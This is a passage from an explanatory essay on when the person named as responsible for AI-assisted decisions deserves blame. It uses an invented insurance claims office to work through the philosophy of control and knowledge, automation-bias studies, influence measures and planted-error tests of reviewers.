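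Responsibility also depends on whether the person is accused of an act or a failure to act. Fischer and Ravizza discuss a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to bother swimming out. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him. He deserves blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for not saving the child. If the software denies claims unless an officer steps in, the officer whose button did not work resembles this man. If it waits for her confirmation, she is more like Jones. An investigator therefore needs the event log showing what triggered the letter, as well as the record of who clicked.

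The ability to do otherwise is the better default standard for blame over an outcome. It is easier to document, and where the standards differ it errs in favor of the named person. Guidance control is still useful because it explains why the broken button does not clear this officer of all blame. She approved a denial she knew was wrong, and the fault doesn't excuse that because she didn't know about it.

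### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) turn similar ideas into conditions for people who supervise AI systems. They take the purpose of supervision to be reducing risk, and argue that a supervisor can do this only with causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access needs a separate test.

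Causal power is the power to establish "a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. How much is sufficient depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas someone reviewing an AI tool for university admissions may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues contrast causal power with pseudo-options, which seem to influence the system but make no relevant difference. Their examples are a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that by default ignores what the human does. An unattractive option, such as halting a production line for fun, can still be real because it would have an effect.

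Self-control means that the person can choose "any path of action in their decision situation" and follow through. People may lack it if they are severely sleep-deprived, drunk or having a seizure, or if their job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A reflex can still count as self-control, as when a worker slams the stop button just before a robot hits a colleague.

Sterz and colleagues equate self-control with guidance control, but in practice their account is closer to requiring the ability to do otherwise. Being able to choose any path sounds more like regulative control. Jones could not have chosen differently, since Black would have intervened, so he arguably lacks self-control in their sense even though he has guidance control. They also require causal power, so on their view the officer with the dead button is not responsible for the outcome.

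They sum up their proposal as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They did not derive this from observing supervisors. It follows from their definitions, in which being morally responsible for something means having causal power, epistemic access and self-control in relation to it. The role of intentions is convincing. A racist admissions reviewer who overturns high rankings for applicants of color has power, knowledge and self-control, and so is responsible for those decisions, but the supervision fails because its aim is wrong.

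The equation is less convincing when someone uses it to decide whom to blame. Suppose an officer has time to read only one recommended denial in ten. She reads one, sees that the claim is valid and denies it out of spite. She had enough control to deserve blame for that denial, but an office where officers read one denial in ten does not have effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues deliberately let the meaning of "sufficient" vary with context, which could accommodate this case. But then blame and risk reduction require different amounts of control, and showing that an officer has enough for one does not show that she has enough for the other. Their definition also leaves out an officer who arrives drunk. She lacks self-control at her desk but may still be responsible because she chose to drink.

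### Five checks

These standards can be turned into five checks on the person named on the chart. In the invented office this is the claims manager, but it makes sense to run them on the officers too, since the manager can hardly control decisions that the officers cannot change.

| Check | Evidence to collect | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Limits on which decisions the person may reverse; their permissions in the claims system | A job title, or a policy that the software does not follow |
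| A working means of intervention | A test claim that someone reverses and follows through to payment; event logs | A button that responds on screen but changes nothing |
| Time | Claims per day, minutes per file, the hour at which letters go out | A daily average that hides the busiest days |
| Freedom from penalty | Targets, appraisals and extra paperwork for people who often reverse recommendations | A written promise that nobody will suffer for doing so |
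| Self-control | Shift lengths, breaks, time spent on one task without a change | Treating as a personal failing a lapse that most people would have |

Authority often has limits that the chart leaves out. Suppose the claims manager may reverse denials of up to £5,000 and must send anything larger to the operations director. The manager could then have changed only some of the 285 daily denials, so a single A for all of them is too broad. Douer and Meyer use an older term, the "responsibility-authority double bind", for giving someone a role without the authority to fulfill it.

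The payment records are better evidence of whether overrides work than the officers' screens. In the invented office, 700 recommended payments and 15 reversed denials should lead to 715 payments. If the bank statement shows 700, the reversals are not taking effect. Timing can also turn a real option into a pseudo-option. A manager who sees a list of denials at the end of the month can still have a claim paid, but by then the family may have spent weeks under a leaking roof.

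Time is harder to assess, because an officer can have time to read any particular file without having time to read every file. Suppose that clicking through a recommended payment takes one minute. The 700 payments then take 700 of the officers' 2,100 minutes, and the remaining 1,400 are enough to read 175 of the 300 recommended denials properly. If someone complains about one of the 125 unread denials, an officer could have read that file, but only by leaving another unread. Unless something marked the file as more urgent than the others, the fact that she could have avoided this error shows little, because she lacked the time to avoid errors of this kind.

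A penalty makes an option harder to choose but doesn't remove it. Suppose the office requires a 12-minute report for every reversal. An officer who makes 15 reversals a day then spends 180 minutes on reports, enough time to read 22 more files. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report when they override a system may accept its output if they think they would struggle to explain the override. An officer who denies a claim she knows is valid to save herself 12 minutes still deserves blame. She would have a much better excuse if approving the claim would lose her the job, although she would still have a choice. The excuse is that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to give up a job to approve the claim, and its strength depends on what the claimant stood to lose.

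Self-control is the hardest to document, because fatigue and inattention rarely leave a record. One practical substitute is to compare the person with others in the same job. If most competent officers start confirming without reading after three hours, the lapse comes from the job, and the named person should not bear the blame alone.

### Felt responsibility in the drone experiment

Asking the named person whether they felt in control might seem simpler. Cedric Faas and colleagues collected this kind of evidence in the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*. Participants watched ten forty-second videos of a delivery drone. An alarm signaled a critical situation, such as dangerous weather, and the participant then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. The AI system grayed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left between one and six to choose from, depending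 on the group. The researchers simulated the AI so that the correct action remained available in every video except the last. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

Participants felt less responsible only when a single action was left. Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. The group with one action also decided faster and more accurately, as one would expect when the only action available is the correct one. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove ineffective options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as some meaningful choice remains.

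The last video shows why a sense of responsibility is poor evidence of control. The researchers made every action in it fail so that everyone would experience at least one crash. A participant with six actions to choose from had only pseudo-options, and no more power to save the drone than a participant with one. If participants' sense of responsibility was about that crash, they were all mistaken, and those who felt more responsible were more mistaken.

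Some of the difference between the groups may also reflect mistakes that participants could have avoided. In earlier videos, participants with several actions could crash the drone by choosing badly, whereas those with one could crash it only by rejecting that action or running out of time. The statement about "the crash" did not specify which crash it meant, so participants may have had an earlier one in mind.

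People can also feel less responsible than they are. An officer who clicks through denials all afternoon, with plenty of time to read them, may feel no responsibility for any of them, but that does not excuse her. The experiment is useful evidence of how an interface affects its users, though the participants were novices facing no real consequences. Whether a person had control depends on what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

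### Measuring influence

The five checks establish what a person could do. Decision logs also make it possible to measure how much people's decisions depart from what the AI recommends. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on information theory. When the human makes the final decision and the AI only recommends, it is

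H(X|Y) / H(X)

where Y is the AI's recommendation and X is the human's decision. Douer and Meyer call the result the human's comparative causal responsibility. "Influence" is a safer word, because the number says nothing about whether anyone deserves blame.

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit because nobody can predict how it will land, while a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The entropy of a decision is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over its possible results, where p is the probability of each. H(X) is the uncertainty about the human's decision before the AI's recommendation is known, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the decision and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

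In the invented office, the officers pay 715 of 1,000 claims and deny 285. The probabilities are 0.715 and 0.285, so:

H(X) = 0.715 × 0.484 + 0.285 × 1.811 = 0.862 bits

Now suppose someone knows the recommendation. For the 700 recommended payments there is no uncertainty left, because the officers never overturn them. For the 300 recommended denials, the officers overturn 15, or 5%. A decision that goes one way 5% of the time and the other way 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.286 bits. These cases make up 30% of the total, so:

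H(X|Y) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.286 = 0.086 bits

Dividing 0.086 by 0.862 gives an influence of about 0.10. If the officers overturned only 3 denials a day, the same calculation would give about 0.03.

| What the officers do in the invented office | Reversals a day | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn 3 recommended denials | 3 | 0.03 |
| Overturn 15 recommended denials | 15 | 0.10 |
| Toss a coin for each recommended denial | about 150 | 0.49 |
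| Do the opposite of every recommendation | 1,000 | 0 |

The coin tossers have almost five times the influence of the officers who overturn 15 denials, but their reversals have nothing to do with the merits of the claims. A high value can therefore come from random overrides. Officers who picked their 15 reversals by lottery would have the same influence, 0.10, as officers who found the 15 real errors. Officers in the last row, who always do the opposite of what the AI recommends, get 0 because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision perfectly.

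A low influence score can reflect justified agreement. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends 15 denials a day and the officers catch every one. The vendor then improves the model so that it makes only 3 such errors a day, and the officers still catch them all. Their influence drops from 0.10 to 0.03, although they have the same power and work just as carefully. Careless officers who overturn 3 denials at random would also score 0.03. The control condition concerns people's power to depart from the recommendations, but the score measures how much they used it.

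An office-wide figure can also hide differences between people. If each of the five officers handles 200 claims, including 60 recommended denials, and one officer makes all 15 reversals, her influence is 0.32 and her colleagues' is 0. That would be a good reason to look at how the others work and to check whether their override buttons function.

### How well the measure predicts behavior

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 90 students in two experiments. Participants played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. Intact items tended to be shorter, but the lengths overlapped. A classification system helped by showing a red or green signal. The experiments varied how well participants could tell the two kinds of item apart and how accurate the system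 was. The second experiment also varied the system's threshold, so that one version raised far more alarms. The study compared participants' measured influence in each condition with the influence the model predicted for a perfectly rational inspector.

Across the six conditions, the average measured influence correlated with the prediction at r = 0.98, and participants' ratings of their own contribution correlated with measured influence at 0.943. However, six averages are few for a correlation, and a correlation shows only that the values rise and fall together. For inspectors with weak abilities who had an accurate system, the model predicted an influence of 12%, but the measured influence was 46% in the first experiment and 43% when the researchers repeated that condition in the second.

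Those inspectors overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often. They would have done better by following its signals and ignoring the rectangles. In this condition, more human influence meant worse decisions. An organization that set its staff a target for influence could encourage the same mistake.

The high correlation with participants' own ratings is also weaker evidence about felt responsibility than the term suggests. Those ratings were based on statements about how much participants had used the system's signals and whether they could have done as well without it. People can judge accurately how much they relied on a tool without having a view on whether they would deserve blame for its mistakes.

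The results support Douer and Meyer's main warning that putting a person into a process does not guarantee that the person contributes anything. In their model, a rational user's influence falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling cases apart, if both weigh errors the same way. This can happen even when the person has full authority to overrule the system. Their analysis assumes that people and systems behave consistently over time, so an office that changes its model or hires new officers should calculate the person's influence separately for each period.

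### Judging a single decision

An average over 1,000 claims cannot show who controlled any one of them. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, make this point themselves, because a single event does not provide the probabilities needed to calculate entropy. They propose other measures for single cases, one of which compares the action a person chose with the best action available on the information they had. The score is 1 if the person chose the best action, and it falls towards 0 as the chosen action gets worse. Someone has to put a number on how bad each result would be, and the score depends on the scale they use. If the chosen action is worse by 1 unit, the score is 0.37. If every number is multiplied by ten, the same choice scores 0.00005. The score may help an investigator organize a judgment, but the investigator still has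 to make that judgment.

A more useful approach is to ask what would have happened without the AI. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, compare a process in which an AI passes its uncertain cases to a human with one in which humans decide everything. They call an error avoidable if the human-only process would not have made it, and inevitable if that process would have made it too. They hold the AI and whoever designed the handover responsible for avoidable errors, and the human who decided responsible for inevitable errors in cases the AI passed on. This last step fits badly with the control condition, because if someone would have made the same mistake without the AI, the case may have been beyond them, which is a reason to doubt that they deserve blame.

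The invented office could easily make the same comparison by giving officers a sample of past files without the AI's recommendations and seeing which claims they would pay. If they would pay a claim that they denied when they could see the recommendation, they were able to reach the right decision, and the investigation should find out whether haste, deference to the AI, a penalty for reversing its recommendations or something else stopped them.

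So far this concerns the officers, but the chart names the claims manager. The same formula applies to the manager if Y is the officers' decision and X is the decision after the manager has had a chance to change it. Suppose the manager reopens 2 of the 285 denials each day and has them paid. The manager's influence is then about 0.02. The manager could still have real control if they could reopen any denial and had good reason to leave the other 283 alone. But if the manager sees only the denials that claimants complain about, they could not have changed the rest, and it would be unfair to blame them for one of those denials as if it had been their own decision.

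## Test whether the person could have known the decision was wrong

A claims officer can control a decision, with a working override button, enough time and full authority, and still deny a valid claim because nothing she saw suggested that it was valid. The second test for blame therefore concerns what the named person knew and could have found out. Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge blame requires. AI-assisted decisions add a practical difficulty, because people often miss an AI system's mistakes even when the correct information is on the screen.

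### What a person may need to be aware of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Whether John deserves blame may depend on his awareness of what he was doing, what its consequences could be, why it mattered morally and what else he could have done.

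If John thinks the button is a light switch, he knows he is pressing a button but not that he is starting a treadmill with someone on it, and the second description is what matters. Similarly, an officer who clicks "confirm" knows she is denying a claim but may not know the claim is valid.

Some philosophers think a person is responsible for an injury only if he foresaw that kind of injury. Others think it is enough that he expected someone to get hurt, and many require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. For a claims office, it seems right to require only general knowledge of the possible harm. An officer should know that a wrong denial can leave a household without money for repairs, but she need not foresee that a particular family's ceiling will collapse.

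Philosophers disagree more about whether a person must understand the moral significance of an act to be blamed for it. Suppose an officer denies a claim. She knows that it is valid and that the family needs the money, but she believes that insurers may save money however they can. Some would excuse her unless her moral ignorance is itself her fault, because they think blame requires a belief that the act is wrong. Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert think she only needs to know about the features that make it wrong. Their view is more workable for an organization, because the other view would often give the least scrupulous employees the best excuse.

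Neil Levy argues that blame is appropriate only if the person believed they had other options. Carolina Sartorio disagrees, and uses a variation on Frankfurt's example to argue that a person can be blameworthy even if they know they could not have done otherwise, as long as that belief plays no part in their deliberation. At work, that belief usually does play a part. For example, an officer who has never heard that she can refer a doubtful claim to the manager will not consider doing so.

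A person can be aware enough to be blamed for a decision without knowing that it is wrong. In an example from Gideon Rosen, Dorfman puts what he believes is arsenic in his wife's tea, and she dies. The chemist who sold it to him is a notorious liar who usually sells sugar to would-be poisoners, so Dorfman had poor grounds for his belief and did not strictly know that it was arsenic. He is still just as much to blame. Likewise, an officer who believes that a recommendation is wrong and confirms it anyway cannot excuse herself by pointing out that she had no proof.

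### Knew, was able to know, should have known

Under the strictest standard, a person is directly to blame for an act only if they consciously believed, at the time, that it was wrong. Rosen, Michael Zimmerman, Carl Ginet and, in his earlier work, Levy hold this view. A person who lacked that belief may still be to blame for their ignorance, depending on their earlier choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Levy argues that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they can do by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason from a fact they are not aware of.

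A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy is a hard case for this view. She learned about it last week, but it does not cross her mind at dinner, and the child falls ill. Most people would blame her. Critics add that if only conscious beliefs count, people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they are doing. Zimmerman and Levy accept that, on their view, people are blameworthy much less often than we suppose.

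A more lenient standard for assigning blame requires only that the person could have known the decision was wrong. It comes from philosophers known as capacitarians, including George Sher, Randolph Clarke, Fernando Rudy-Hiller and Samuel Murray. In Sher's best-known case, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school, which normally takes a few minutes. A dispute there takes hours to sort out, and she forgets the dog, which she later finds unconscious. She meant no harm and could not have predicted the dispute, but she still seems to be to blame. Capacitarians explain this by saying that she could and should have remembered the dog.

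Levy doubts that she could have. For Sher, being able to remember means that she would have remembered in an appropriate range of similar situations. If people in her position would hardly ever remember, it is odd to say that she had the ability. But if a single imaginable situation in which she remembers is enough, almost everyone is able to know almost everything. Clarke and Rudy-Hiller look instead at the person's past record. This also has problems, because someone may often forget because they don't care, and someone with a good record may have since lost the ability.

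A standard can also come from the person's role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pilot who begins take-off without realizing that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked, is still engaged. Pilots should know this, regardless of what they are thinking about at the time. Capacitarians use such norms too, but they adjust them to the person's abilities and circumstances, while a standard based on the role alone does not. Negligence law comes close to a role-only standard, since it generally measures people against a reasonable person. A role-only standard gives the wrong answer when a job description requires something nobody in the job could do, such as ensuring that all 285 denials a day are correct.

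The defensible standard for blame is that the person could have known the decision was wrong and their role required them to know. Actual knowledge makes the fault worse. It helps to write the role's requirement as an action, such as "open the file and compare the date on the photograph with the date in the recommendation," because an officer can decide to do this and it leaves a record. A requirement to "notice wrong dates" calls for a state of mind, which nobody can produce at will.

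Take the family in the invented office whose valid claim the officers denied because the AI system had misread a date.

| Person in the invented office | Knew | Was able to know | Should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who saw the correct date and denied the claim anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer who opened the file, had plenty of time and overlooked the date | No | Yes, if competent officers usually notice such dates | Yes |
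| Officer who never opened the file because the day was too full | No | Only by leaving another file unread | On paper |
| Claims manager, who sees only monthly totals | No | No | Only if the role includes checking denials |

### Four things the named person needs

A tester can check these requirements by looking for the information a named person needs: facts about the case from a source other than the AI, how often the system is wrong and where its errors fall, what each available intervention does, and how the decision affects people. Judging single cases also needs to be distinguished from judging the whole system. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at which one group discussed software that matches applicants to jobs. The group separated reviewing individual matches from monitoring the algorithm's performance, because long-term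 discrimination is a different kind of risk from one bad match.

| What the person needs | What it makes them aware of | For each case or for the system | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from a source other than the AI | What they are really doing, such as denying a valid claim | Each case | Logs showing which original documents the person opened |
| The error rate and where the errors fall | How likely a bad result is | The system, updated when the model changes | Error rates by type of claim, and proof that the person received them |
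| The effect of each intervention | The alternatives | The system, plus any limits on the case | Asking the person what each button does, then testing it |
| What the decision does to those affected | Consequences and moral significance | The system, plus any unusual hardship in the case | Complaints and follow-up calls the person has read |

Facts about the case are the only thing a person always needs for each decision. The AI's explanation does not count as a source for these facts, because a system that has misread a date will repeat the wrong date in its explanation. A summary written by the same system has the same weakness, so the officer needs the photograph itself.

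People are often given error rates in a form that is of little use. Suppose the vendor in the invented office reports that the system is right on 97% of claims, which allows 30 wrong recommendations in 1,000. If all 30 are denials, one recommended denial in ten is wrong, and an officer who has only the 97% figure would not guess this. Knowing which kinds of claims the system gets wrong is even more useful than knowing the error rate for denials. If the system mostly fails on handwritten dates, and 40 of the day's 300 recommended denials involve one, the officers could read all 40 properly in 320 minutes, less than a sixth of their combined working day.

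A manager who has system-wide information but no facts about individual cases can fairly answer for the threshold, the sampling or the decision to keep using the model, provided they also have some control over them. They could not have known that a particular denial was wrong.

### How often people miss an AI's errors

People do not always use the facts available to them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An officer who confirms the AI's wrong denial makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks signs of fraud in a claim because the AI raised no alert makes an error of omission.

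*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders scored the reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants in both groups used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

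An older study of mammograms found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated, and a run of perfect suggestions followed by a 30% error rate is unusual, so these figures do not apply directly to hospitals. But they show that capable people can fail at a task they usually do well when a machine suggests a wrong answer.

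In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomized experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, and when they had a more favorable attitude to AI. The invented office's 12-minute report for each reversal is extra work of this kind. The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, notes that earlier findings conflict and may depend on the task, so giving officers more minutes may not be enough.

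### Explanations, delayed display and training

Organizations often respond to this problem by adding explanations to the AI's recommendations, with mixed results. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. One reason, according to a study cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), is that people treat explanations as "a general signal of competence" and do not assess each one's content.

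*Trusting the Tool* summarizes research in which explanations did reduce overreliance when verifying the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. In the invented office, "high risk given claim history" gives an officer nothing to check, while "Damage on 3 March, before the policy began; see the photograph on page 4" directs her to the evidence. If following such a pointer takes two minutes, checking all 300 recommended denials takes 600 minutes. The officers have 1,400 minutes left after clicking through the payments, so they could give every denial at least this check. But an officer who looks only at page 4 will miss a document on page 9 that the AI overlooked.

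Another approach is to hide the recommendation until the person has decided. Both *Trusting the Tool* and the European Union paper report that this can reduce overreliance, and the latter gives AI-assisted radiology as an example. People may not ask for it, though, because in a study that *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* quotes, people coped best with the AI's mistakes in the conditions they liked and trusted least. It also takes a lot of time, because an officer must read the file to form her own view, and the office has time to do this for at most 175 recommended denials.

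Delaying the display of the system's recommendation, even in only a sample of cases, gives a tester unusually direct evidence of what the person could have known. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a proposal to measure automation bias by counting the cases in which a person switches from a correct first judgment to the system's wrong one. An officer who correctly writes "pay", then sees the recommendation and changes her answer to "deny", was plainly able to know that denial was wrong, so the investigation can focus on why she changed her mind.

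Warnings about particular cases look promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The design also cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case-by-case warnings. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people need to know which cases the AI is likely to get wrong.

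Training is the easiest thing for organizations to document. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, yet the errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that training was useless. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions research suggesting that doctors gain more from AI support when they have had such training, but this does not establish that training helps them catch bad advice.

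A training certificate shows little about whether someone could have spotted an error, because it records only that they attended, or perhaps passed a quiz, when they knew errors were the subject. Professional experience seems to protect people better. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, training level was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants. The content of the training also matters. The European Union paper recommends including cases in which the system failed, since experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias. Organizations also have legal duties to train people, but meeting those duties does not show what a person could have noticed while busy at work.

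### Planting known errors

The officers in the invented office agree with 95% of the recommended denials. Police officers using VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, also followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to an audit that the European Union paper cites. Neither figure shows whether the officers would notice a mistake, which can only be tested on cases where the mistakes are known in advance.

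Airport security has done this for years with Threat Image Projection software, which inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether they spotted the item. The test images measure detection and also help maintain it, because people become less vigilant when real errors are rare. The medical trials used the same principle, with wrong recommendations in half of the cases.

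In the invented office, the tester takes 50 old claims that careful reviewers have agreed were valid and gives each a recommendation to deny. The tester adds two a day to the queue over 25 working days, because adding all 50 in one day would mean 400 more minutes of reading and might make the officers suspicious. The officers know that the office runs such tests but not when. The tester stops the letters for these claims before they go out, and counts an error as caught only if an officer overturns the denial for a relevant reason.

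The officers catch 8 of the 50, or 16%. With so few files, luck could have moved the result a good way in either direction. The Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating the range for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught (0.16), n is the number of planted errors (50) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It runs from about 8% to 29%. Even on the optimistic end, officers let most wrong denials through. They do better than random clicking, since they overturn only 5% of recommended denials overall.

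The result can also be used to check the vendor's figure of 97%. If the 15 daily reversals are all correct and officers catch real errors as often as planted ones, those 15 are 16% of the AI's wrong recommendations to deny. The AI then makes about 94 such errors each day, of which 79 reach claimants. The ends of the interval put the total between about 52 and 188, but the vendor's figure implies only 30. Either the vendor's figure is too high, or the planted errors were harder to spot than real ones, or some of the reversals were mistakes. Having experienced reviewers read a random sample of denials would help settle which.

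The event logs show why the officers missed the errors. Suppose they opened 12 of the 50 files with planted errors, and all 8 errors they caught were in those 12. They caught 67% of the errors in the files they opened and none in the rest, so the main problem is unopened files. With only 12 opened files, though, the true catch rate for opened files could be anywhere from 39% to 86%. Results for individual officers are even less certain. An officer who catches none of her ten planted errors could still have a true catch rate as high as 28%.

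Glaring errors in a planted-error test will make the officers look more alert than they are, and overly subtle ones will make them look less alert. It helps to copy the kinds of error found in upheld complaints and add some from the unchallenged sample, because claimants don't complain about errors they cannot see.

### What catch rate would justify blame for one missed error

Suppose an officer confirms one of these wrong denials and the claimant complains. If competent officers under the same conditions catch 16% of such errors, about five in six would have missed this one. This fits Levy's objection about Alessandra, because the officer would notice the error in so few similar situations that it is hard to say she was able to notice it. Blaming her would amount to blaming her for not being exceptional.

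The answer depends on what counts as a similar situation. Suppose the tester gives the same officers 50 comparable files in a quiet room, with eight minutes for each and no AI recommendation, and they find 43 of the errors. This shows they have the skill. A fair comparison for the complaint, however, keeps fixed whatever the officer could not change, such as the staffing and the screen design, and varies what was up to her, such as which files she opened. The quiet-room result mainly shows how much the office's working conditions reduce the number of errors officers find.

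Philosophers have not set a threshold. A reasonable minimum is that most competent people under those conditions would have caught the error, because it is unreasonable to expect something most of them would fail to do. If the officers had caught 40 of the 50, the interval would run from 67% to 89%, well above half. A dismissal should require stronger evidence than a mild reprimand does.

Even a high catch rate is not enough to blame an officer for missing an error. An officer who catches 90% of errors will miss about 5 in every 50, and nothing may distinguish those 5 occasions from the other 45. Some capacitarians would call such a miss a culpable mistake. Levy replies that if noticing is partly a matter of chance, failing to notice cannot fall short of what is reasonably expected. Given this disagreement, an organization should look for further evidence, such as an unopened file on a quiet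 day or a warning that the officer dismissed, before it blames anyone.

A low catch rate does not excuse everyone either. It is irrelevant if the officer knew that this claim was valid, and it matters less if the error was much more obvious than the planted ones. It may also reflect indifference, since a team that does not care about claimants will catch few errors however capable it is. Comparing the live results with the quiet-room results, and checking how the officers used their spare minutes, can help distinguish indifference from overload.

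To test whether the claims manager, whom the chart names, could have known, the tester has to count how many of the 42 planted errors the officers missed appear in anything the manager receives. If the manager gets only monthly totals, none will. After reading the test results, the manager still cannot tell which denials are wrong but knows that most wrong ones get through.

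## If a test fails, examine the earlier choices behind it

Someone who had no control over a decision, or could not have known that it was wrong, may still deserve blame if their earlier choice put them in that position. An officer who cannot recognize an error because she skipped the training session that explained it is in a different position from one who was never offered training. Philosophers call this derivative responsibility because it rests on an earlier choice for which the person was directly responsible.

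### The drunk driver

The standard example is a drunk driver. In *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009), Dan gets drunk at a party and drives home with reflexes so impaired that he runs over a pedestrian. By then he could not have avoided the collision, but he is still responsible for it because he could have chosen not to get drunk, and everyone knows or should know what alcohol does to drivers. A driver whose new medication has an unknown side effect may be just as impaired, but *More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014) notes that we would not blame him.

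The earlier choice must therefore pass the same two tests as any other decision, and it must have led to the later failure. Philosophers call this search for an earlier choice "tracing". The tracing condition of meaningful human control has a similar name but concerns whether someone who designs or uses a system understands the system and their responsibility for it.

Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. According to *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer, 2016), Matt King argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains the blame in such cases. Andrew Khoury holds that people are never blameworthy for the consequences of their actions, which matter only as evidence of the attitude behind what they did. Shabo replies that this leaves out a drunk person's decision to drive, which is not a consequence in Khoury's sense but still needs explaining. Khoury's view does have a practical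 advantage, because an investigator can judge a careless choice without proving that it caused a particular harm.

### The regress argument

Dan knew the risk when he started drinking. Many people who do wrong in ignorance did not realize earlier, either, that they were making a mistake. Zimmerman in 1997 and Rosen in 2004 argued that this undermines much of the blame people ordinarily assign. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, their argument runs roughly as follows:

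1. Someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for their ignorance.
2. Nobody can simply decide what to believe. So a person is to blame for their ignorance only if it came from an earlier act or omission for which they are to blame.
3. They are to blame for that earlier act only if they knew it was wrong, or if they were to blame for not knowing. In the second case, the search moves back to a still earlier act.
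4. So the search can end in blame only at an act that the person consciously believed to be wrong, all things considered, and did anyway.
5. Such acts are rare, or at least hard to identify. So much of the blame people assign for wrongs done in ignorance is unwarranted.

Suppose an officer in the invented office skips a training session about the AI system's errors with handwritten dates. Months later, she confirms a wrong denial based on a handwritten date. If she thought she ought to attend because claimants might suffer otherwise, but stayed away, the search ends there and she is to blame. If she thought the session was optional, step 3 is to find out why. Perhaps she had deleted the invitation unread, as she does with most emails from that sender. She didn't think this was wrong either, so the search goes back further and may never reach a choice she is to blame for.

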